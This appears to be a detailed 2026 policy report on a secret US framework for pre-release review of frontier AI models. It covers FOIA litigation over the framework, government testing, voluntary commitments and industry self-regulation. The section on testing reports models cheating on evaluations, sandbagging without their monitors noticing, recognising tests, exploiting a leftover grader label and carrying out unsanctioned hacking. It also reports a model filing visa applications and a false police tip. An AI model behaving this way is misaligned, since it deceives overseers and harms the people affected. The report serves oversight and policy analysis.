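Keeping the framework unpublished does little harm to a developer of weak models, which will never come near the threshold. It matters more to a company training an open-weight model for release next year. Officials may end the exemption for open-weight models before then, so the company has to decide whether to leave a month for a review.

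Among companies, startups whose closed models are approaching the frontier probably have the strongest grievance. They need to know whom to contact, how long an answer takes and what they may do with the model while they wait. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read a draft in July and secured a concession on A/B testing. Startups that depend on the same kind of testing had to learn of the concession from the press and cannot check its terms.

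Other people need the text because they might receive a model early, or might want to. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit's lawsuit over the framework, lists among those affected independent and open-source software developers, who seem to have no way of becoming trusted partners. This undercuts the administration's own best argument. If early access is meant to let defenders repair their software first, officials should especially want to reach the volunteers who maintain widely used code, but those volunteers cannot apply under criteria they have never seen.

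Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy stops the usual checks on government from working. Congress cannot properly oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and "courts cannot review action they cannot identify". The June export controls illustrate the problem for courts. Legion LegalTech could sue over Anthropic's letter because everyone knew the letter existed. If officials quietly removed a company from a list of trusted partners, the company might never learn that it had anything to challenge.

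### What outside researchers could check

Researchers want the text so they can look for mistakes. Protect Democracy contrasts the framework with the response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's 37-page report on why its safeguards had failed came out about six weeks after the attack, along with the outside investigators' account. Other developers could compare the two accounts and change their own test environments. But none of them can find out whether the government's review tests for the same kind of escape, or whether their new safeguards conflict with the framework.

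Publishing even a page of text lets outsiders find gaps in it. By July, readers of the June order had noticed that it neither defined a covered model nor set out a procedure for responding to threats. The officials who drafted the framework may have fixed these problems or carried them over into a longer document.

This argument has a limit, because a researcher who read the framework could find a missing deadline or an unworkable definition but not a badly designed hacking test. The government would need reviewers with security clearances to check the tests, but publishing the procedure would at least show whether the government has such reviewers.

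### From the senators' letter to the lawsuit

The five Democratic senators made an early formal approach to the administration in their August 3 letter. They asked who judges a model to be a risk, by what standards, and what recourse companies have. A published framework should answer those questions. Conner still considered similar questions open in mid-October, so any full answers the senators received were not made public.

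Others used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had filed a request by August 5. He told Mitchell that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records".

Two days later, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's full text within 20 business days. The group also asked who was participating and what legal authority the government relied on, and requested the same information about Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

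The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need longer because of "limited resources to search, locate, and review the records", according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). Its report for the third quarter of the fiscal year does list a backlog of 144 requests (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). But the office is unlikely to have needed long to find the framework, which it had shown to visiting companies less than two weeks earlier.

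Protect Democracy sued on September 1, accusing the administration of running a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would make the agencies finish searching for records by September 15 and release all non-exempt ones by September 30. Protect Democracy concedes in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that courts rarely grant these injunctions in records cases, but it cites exceptions in which judges ordered quick releases because the records would soon be useless, including cases about warrantless wiretapping and a presidential impeachment.

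Some of its reasons for hurrying were stronger than others. One was that Congress had to decide by September 30 whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. A senior official had said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. That was a good reason to release Gold Eagle's terms quickly, but it had less to do with the framework. Another was that developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so each month of delay meant more reviews under rules that outsiders could not examine. This reason applied directly to the framework and did not depend on Congress's deadline.

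Protect Democracy also argued that the framework affected decisions other people had to make. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists a supporting declaration from Josh Becker, a California state senator. The state's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal government was asking of the same companies.

The campaign broadened a week later. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had written to the White House. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties online, led the letter. According to Stan, the signatories argued that secrecy would entrench the biggest developers while everyone else worked without knowing what the framework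 said. CBS News and Conner both noted that the text was still unpublished.

### The 132 pages and the October refusal

The White House science office responded quickly to the lawsuit. By September 15, Protect Democracy had received 132 pages from the office and shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. Almost every page was blocked out in gray. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported that the pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Kratsios's involvement was expected, because the June order required officials to consult him. Marcus found no readable account of how a review works.

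Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, told Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for mistakes. She also said she expected to agree on a timetable with the government soon. In a joint report to the court that day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

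On October 30 the government declined to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny, a small outlet, gives the fullest account, based on a letter and index that Protect Democracy posted. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and considered every page exempt.

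The index, which describes each record without disclosing its contents, is more informative than the 132 pages were. It gives the framework's title, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and lists a seven-page draft of an executive order dated May 24, three days after Trump cancelled the signing. The draft includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the government offered it as its record of the legal basis for both the framework and Gold Eagle. The draft is more than two months older than the finished framework, so it cannot contain an analysis of the final terms. Other legal advice may exist, but if the search was complete, officials wrote down surprisingly little about their authority after Trump signed the order.

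The remaining 28 records are communications telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. They run from June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, to September 17. Officials were approving lists of partners before the framework existed and continued for at least six weeks after finishing it. These records are some of the best evidence that the arrangement is in use, although the index does not identify the developers or the partners.

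The government said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. If so, officials may mostly have been choosing from customers the developers already had. That would weaken the argument that government involvement brings in rural hospitals and small utilities that a developer would overlook. Nothing in the index is described as terms for joining Gold Eagle.

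Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6, and there seems to have been none since. No copy of the framework, official or leaked, seems to have become public by early December 2026. Gizmodo printed the May draft of the order in full, but the ban on scanning or photographing the framework's final text probably helped keep it from leaking. Companies marked up an earlier draft of the framework in July, so copies of that version may still exist outside the government.

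### What could stay secret

Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks and thresholds, so the reasons for keeping the tests secret, though good, don't justify refusing its request. The risk of publishing the framework has to be judged part by part. The table below does this for the parts that the June order and the reporting suggest the framework contains, and for an appeals procedure, which it may lack.

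| Part | Risk from publishing it | Likely treatment under records law |
|---|---|---|
| Contact office, steps and deadlines | Almost none | Hard to withhold unless validly classified |
| General definition of a covered model | Small | Hard to withhold unless validly classified |
| Response to a bad result, and any appeal | Almost none | Hard to withhold unless validly classified |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Small | Hard to withhold unless validly classified |
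| Security arrangements for a model under review | Real for locations and technical details, small for general duties | Partial release |
| Names of trusted partners | Real, since attackers would learn who has the model | Possibly exempt as confidential business information |
| Exact threshold | Real, since a developer could aim just below it | Exempt if properly classified |
| Test tasks | Serious, since attackers and developers could train models on them | Exempt if properly classified |

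The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records on request, except for material they may withhold under one of nine exemptions. Even then, an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. If the requester sues, the agency must justify withholding the material, and the judge considers the question afresh.

The government can rely on Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information, to withhold the tests and the threshold. The June order classified the benchmarking process, and judges usually defer to officials on what would damage national security. The government also claimed Exemption 1 for the framework itself, but that claim is weaker. An official had implied on August 3 that the text was unclassified, and company staff read it the next day. A 2009 executive order allows the government to classify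 a document after someone has requested it, but only with the involvement of senior officials. In its letter, the government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That might be true of a paragraph about how the NSA stores a model, but it is hard to believe that disclosing a deadline could cause such damage.

The claim that no part of the seven pages can be released separately is even harder to accept. A framework written to carry out the June order presumably repeats some of it, such as the 30-day limit, and the order has been public in the Federal Register since June 5.

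The government also cited Exemption 3, which covers information that another law protects. For that other law, it relied on the same 2015 cybersecurity act that Congress was debating in September. The act shields information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. It might cover some of what developers sent in, but it is an odd basis for withholding rules that the government wrote itself.

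Exemption 5, which protects privileged communications within and between agencies, is harder to call. One of its privileges covers advice and drafts that come before a decision. The May 24 draft order is a typical example, and Protect Democracy will probably struggle to get it. This privilege fits the framework poorly because the framework is a finished text that officials showed to outside companies. The presidential communications privilege is a greater threat to the group's case because it can also cover final documents.

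Hammond's claim that the cyber director's office and the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege" is too broad, because the privilege protects the president's decision-making and can extend to papers that close advisers prepare for him. But Trump had assigned the framework to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to use in dealing with companies, so it looks much more like agency policy than advice to a president. The cyber director's office has also accepted that the records law applies to it, and in March it proposed rules for handling requests in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).

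The hardest question is whether to publish the names of trusted partners. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, and a developer has an ordinary business interest in keeping its customer list from rivals. Publishing the names could also give hackers a list of places to steal a powerful model from. But outsiders would need the names to check for favoritism. The government could instead publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry, which would reveal a strange pattern without identifying individual partners.

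Even if Protect Democracy has the better argument on procedure, it may not get the text soon. Freedom of Information Act requests often take months even without a dispute. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. The government refused Protect Democracy's request in 84 days, and the group now has to contest each exemption while developers keep releasing models. The judge can shorten the dispute by reading the seven-page framework in private to check whether the exemptions apply.

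## Whether short government tests and voluntary promises make models safer

Publishing the framework would show who tests a model and what officials do with the results, but not whether the testing makes anyone safer. Government testers have examined unreleased frontier models since 2024, and AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023, so there is some evidence about both approaches.

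### What government testers have found

Goldman reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. According to the Congressional Research Service, CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Much of the detailed evidence therefore comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

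The AI Security Institute's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is one of the best documented government tests. The model took over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants. But it got stuck in that network's ordinary IT sections, so the institute warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

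The warning was justified, because the institute later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model that did better. It completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the corporate network in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* An early test can therefore understate what a model will be able to do by the time customers get it, which supports the framework's reported preference for testing nearly finished models.

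AISI's report on the April test does not give the length of its access or mention any change Anthropic made in response. Anthropic restricted the model's release, but it already had its own alarming results about the model's ability to build exploits. AISI's test gave others a reason to believe those results, which is useful but does not make the model safer.

American testers have found flaws that a developer could fix. OpenAI said that work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, revealed two new vulnerabilities in its AI agent. According to CyberScoop, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI's engineers first considered the vulnerabilities "useless" because of other safeguards, but researchers found a way to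 combine them with a known method of hijacking AI systems.

A finding like this gives engineers something specific to repair. The June order's benchmark instead measures how well a model attacks other systems. A high score doesn't identify a fault in the model, but developers can use it to judge how strong the safeguards need to be, and defenders can use it to judge how quickly they need to patch.

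GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a less encouraging case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. But on September 28, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models.

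Both results could be right, because a model may behave better in routine programming and worse in a particular kind of hacking exercise. OpenAI may have heard about the British result before it became public, but customers learned of it 25 days after the launch.

### What a test can miss

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers typically get days instead of weeks to test a model. AISI and another outside evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, testers can design tests for a particular model, fix the ones that don't work, and rerun those that give surprising results.

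By that standard, the June order's window is generous. Thirty consecutive days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, and the longest assessments Charnock and colleagues describe last more than 20 business days. Critics who call the review too short have a weak case if developers offer the full 30 days, but the order lets them offer less.

Testers can miss flaws even when they have more time. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak of Fable 5 despite thousands of hours of testing before its launch.

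The results also depend on what testers are allowed to do with a model. Testers with "black-box" access can only send it questions and read the answers, while those with "white-box" access can examine its internal calculations and train it further. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with deeper access miss fewer dangerous abilities. They suggest white-box access for models that are a large jump in capability, or when a release decision depends on the results. Their paper reviews existing practice and research and does not measure how many more dangers deeper access would uncover, but the reasoning seems sound.

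Some covered models would fit that description, but the June order promises only "access", without specifying the kind. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained a model and what their own tests found. It presents these questions as a possible drawback for the companies, but the questions would probably also make the government's conclusions more reliable.

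The Astra tests show how much depends on the effort testers put in. Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on the targets with the strongest protections.

OpenAI's experts got further. They had Astra attack a widely used browser, using up to 64 subagents, or helper copies, without expert advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The two groups tested Astra on different targets and may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". Still, a government that had only Irregular's results might have concluded that well-protected systems were safe from Astra.

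OpenAI decided that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on its cyber risk scale, and strengthened its safeguards before launch. It encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored all internal use of the model with software tools, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. This is the clearest published example of tests changing how a developer handled a model. But OpenAI relied heavily on its own tests, and its policy required safeguards at that level even for internal use. The June order does not tie any particular safeguard to the government's threshold.

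### Models that cheat or recognize a test

Some models try to pass a test without doing the task. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked for this sometimes tried to cheat in hacking exercises, for example by searching the internet for answers or attacking the system running the test instead of the intended target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI considers its figures minimums because it used another AI model to look for cheating, and that model may have missed some.

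Asking the models about their cheating did not help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so a model could wrongly cross the framework's threshold. Testers can guard against this by reading the records of each run, and AISI does so by hand before it publishes a score. As far as it knows, undetected cheating has not affected its published results. But the work is slow, and the institute worries that faster releases will leave testers too little time for it. It also notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI, which is part of the American government, has found cheating too and built a tool to search its old test records for it.

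A model could also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this in a test without its monitors noticing, but only after researchers told it to try. A tester who gets a low score from such a model therefore cannot rule out sandbagging just by reading the model's reasoning, although the result does not suggest that Astra sandbags unprompted.

A model could sandbag more easily if it knew it was being tested, and it is difficult to hide a test from a capable agent. In an experiment AISI described in April, an agent inside one of its closed test environments identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

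This is a bigger problem for tests of behavior than for tests of skill. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has shown that it can, even if it detected that the network was fake. But a model that follows its instructions during a test may only have learned to do so when it is being watched. OpenAI itself listed Astra's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its findings about the model's alignment. The June order's benchmark measures cyber capability, so it is less exposed to this problem than a test for the kind of misbehavior seen in the summer's incidents would be.

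### What changes when the tests are secret

Classified tests have most of the same limits. The NSA's testers can also run out of time, use a weak setup or miss cheating. Secrecy does protect the tests from one problem, which the Astra results illustrate.

ExploitBench is a public benchmark in which a model has to exploit known flaws in V8, the component of some web browsers that runs JavaScript code. Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used one it recalled from a later year. OpenAI then built an internal version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. The administration's decision to keep its own tasks secret also helps keep them out of training data.

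But tests also contain mistakes, and secrecy makes them harder to find. While using SEC-bench Pro, another public benchmark, OpenAI discovered that the automatic grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model had found. It improved the grader and told the benchmark's maintainer, so other users could benefit. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, some versions of Astra used a label containing "single_true", left in the test environment, to work out how many answers were correct. OpenAI retired that test. The NSA presumably makes similar errors, but far fewer people could notice them.

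A test can also become too easy. When AISI gave Mythos Preview its six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert eight hours or more, the model completed all of them on every attempt, even though AISI had capped the amount of text it could process. AISI acknowledged that some of the latest models were at the limit of what its tests could measure, and began developing harder tests. If the NSA's benchmark became too easy, outsiders would not know. Officials could still use it to classify the strongest models as covered, but not to tell hospitals and banks how much more dangerous this year's model was than last year's.

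The published evaluations are therefore good evidence that a government can learn something important about a model before its release, including through secret tests, but much weaker evidence that the American government's tests are any good. AISI's results are credible largely because the institute describes its methods, the number of attempts and the reasons a score might mislead. The NSA may be just as careful, but the public can judge its tests only by its reputation for expertise.

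### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, President Biden's White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models internally and externally for dangers such as cyberattacks, to share information about risks with governments, and to protect their models' weights from theft. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Trump repealed Biden's AI order but left these commitments in place.

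Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

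The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which joined a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The later group had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so lack of time is probably not the main reason for its lower average.

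| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Tools to identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% average |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% average |
| Security of model weights | 17% average |
| Non-public information shared with government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Testing that covers all the listed risks | 2 of 16 companies |
| A program to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 companies |

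The highest average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. The paper also gives a second figure of 22.9% for weight security, but the scores it reports for individual companies cannot add up to more than 17%.

The result most relevant to the framework concerns sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, because they had agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, direct access to their models. The other 14 companies had also promised to share information, about a year earlier or, in Apple's case, a few months earlier.

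That has since improved. After CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) counted every major American frontier lab as a participant, though the five companies it names do not include Meta, another original signatory. By Wang and colleagues' standard, Google and Microsoft would now probably earn the point as well, nearly three years after they made the promise. The agreements came a month after Mythos Preview, when companies also had reason to fear harsher measures, so the 2023 commitments probably don't deserve the credit.

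A company could keep its promise and still score zero, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. This matters most for weight security, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, might have tested their models just as thoroughly if the White House had never asked.

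An earlier check had the same difficulty. According to Wang and colleagues, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. She found more progress on testing and marking AI-generated content than on sharing information and public reporting. The companies seem to have been quicker to do technical work they could control than to let outsiders see the results.

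This record suggests that the largest closed developers will mostly take part in the framework and that other companies will be less reliable. The framework has one advantage over the 2023 commitments, which were so vague that researchers struggled to decide what counted as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy". It is much easier to tell whether a company has met a request for access to a particular model by a particular date. But researchers could score the 2023 commitments only because the White House had published them and named the companies. Nobody outside government and the participating companies could score compliance with the framework. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies making them, and be open to public verification. The framework may meet the first two conditions, but it cannot meet the third while it is unpublished.

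### CAISI's money and leadership

Voluntary testing also depends on competent testers. CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026, the administration dismissed a new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within days of his start. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term and then at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit.

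Fall resigned after a few months. The center had not had a permanent leader since, and the head of NIST was also its acting director, according to a November 8 Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The AP called the center "tiny" and reported other departures. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress approved that amount in January, and even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered the center underfunded.

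The center could still do useful work with that money, as its findings about OpenAI's agent show. But careful testing takes a lot of labor, so a 30-day window helps only if the center has enough staff. If several developers launch models in the same month, as they have in 2026, a small staff has to test fewer of them or test each one less thoroughly.

By October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that about six months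 earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics feared that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

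Neither report contains evidence that anyone altered a result. The center was not very independent before, either, because it belonged to a department whose secretary had used export controls against a company the center was testing. The new arrangement matters more because the center had already stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. If testers publish their methods and scores, outsiders can notice when a conclusion changes for political reasons. A published evaluation could also have shown whether the administration or Anthropic was right to cite the center's work in the dispute over Fable 5.

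The center still publishes some work. NIST's list of the center's publications includes draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, and an entry about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. But all the recent model evaluations on that list are of Chinese models. AISI's list shows joint pre-release evaluations of American models with its US counterpart in November and December 2024, and none since. The American public can therefore read its government's findings about models the framework does not cover, but not about the models it was written for.

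Britain's experience suggests that publication matters more than where the testers work. AISI is also part of a government, yet it disclosed in August that its own tests had led to unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. It published an account of its new security measures on October 1 and an analysis of the model's behavior on October 23.

### Why the NSA decides

The June order let the director of the NSA decide which models are covered, although CAISI had the agreements with developers and experience testing their models. This choice makes sense because the NSA knows more about breaking into computer systems than almost anyone and already has the staff and facilities for classified tests. It can also judge whether a model's skills would be new to a foreign intelligence service, which a civilian agency would find difficult.

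However, the NSA may also want to use the models. Three days after signing the June order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. That instruction gives the NSA a reason to set the threshold low, since a lower threshold brings more models in early. There is no evidence that the NSA has done this, and a developer could refuse because the framework is voluntary.

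CAISI could provide a check on the NSA by running its own hacking tests on the same models and publishing the scores. Developers and Congress could then see whether the NSA was treating similar models alike, while the classified tasks stayed secret. CAISI would need permission to publish and more money, and it seemed to have neither in November.

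## Whether binding rules followed

Critics who called the framework safety theater expected it to remain unenforceable, while those who called it licensing expected it to become a means of government control. Four months after the August meeting, no federal statute or regulation required developers to submit models for review. But officials had begun to describe other things they wanted from AI companies as compulsory, and three states had passed laws with firm deadlines.

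### A regulator run by the industry

Developers had asked for more oversight over the summer. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

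The administration drafted an executive order for an industry self-regulatory body, but the draft had reportedly stalled by late August. One such body, FINRA, is a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It has this power because federal law requires most brokerages to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

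Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled their planned standards body on FINRA, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they planned to run it without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

This plan copies FINRA but leaves out the mandatory membership that gives FINRA its power. A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot keep dealing with the public, but a developer that left the new authority could keep selling its models, and other developers could decline to join. Competitors that jointly decide when a model is fit for sale might also face antitrust complaints, which a statute could prevent.

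The argument for keeping the White House at a distance is still a good one. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator that the president controls. After the June export controls, companies had reason to agree. A president would find it harder to turn an independent body against a company he dislikes, though that body would have to show it could be tough on the companies paying for it.

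The idea of official backing remained after the draft stalled. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization. Clayton knows the FINRA model well because he chaired the SEC in Trump's first term. His permission would not require any company to join the organization.

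### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign the accord.

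The accord calls for four layers of controls. A developer's engineers should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. A separate internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the developer's board should receive reports from all three and make sure that somebody fixes the problems they find.

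Alder should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. This addresses the summer's incidents more directly than the framework does. The June order puts the framework under the heading "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" (Federal Register, 2026), whereas the accord also covers training. The accord would therefore apply to the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, even though OpenAI never planned to release that model. The accord has no reported exemption for open-weight models, and two of its signers, Meta and Nvidia, had lobbied for such models.

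The government has no part in the four layers. A company chooses its own auditor, and neither Mascellino nor Axios mentions a requirement to publish the auditor's findings. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the commitments may become more specific. For now, an outsider could check whether Alder has a board committee but would struggle to tell whether the committee does anything useful.

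Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. But it created no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and CBS News called the controls voluntary in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

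A public promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers and has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. If a signer advertised independent audits but had never hired an auditor, the FTC might have a case. A case against a company whose controls existed but were poor would be much harder to bring.

The same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order was binding, unlike the safety framework, but it dealt with terminology. Trump also asked Congress to put the new term into law.

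Amodei, one of the signers, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute thought the accord was positive in many ways but left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londoño, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

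According to Mascellino, the framework says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and that the companies are committed to them regardless. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes Washington as considering giving the agreement legal force, which overstates a distant possibility. Basu's description of a "vague reference" is more accurate.

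The accord also weakens the administration's case for keeping the framework secret. Trump posted the accord's full text, one page plus a page of signatures, on his social media site. The administration could evidently publish a voluntary agreement with AI companies, yet it was still withholding the framework.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Susie Wiles, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

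Trump gave the force the job of coordinating federal work on AI and the government's dealings with outside groups. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists these groups as consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the force would have.

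A task force can coordinate its members' existing powers, but a president cannot give it new power over private companies just by announcing it. Ferguson can investigate deception. Michael's department buys AI and had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Commerce secretary, who used export controls in June, was not among the four leaders Trump named.

### The demand of October 9

The force made its first public demand within a week. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said nobody had processed the applications and the model had not broken into any system. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide. The force said Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

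In a statement to Axios on Friday, the force's leaders told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote, calling it a "critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the statement in full.

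The full text cites no statute, regulation or executive order. It also doesn't define an incident, name an office to notify or set a deadline other than "immediately". Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

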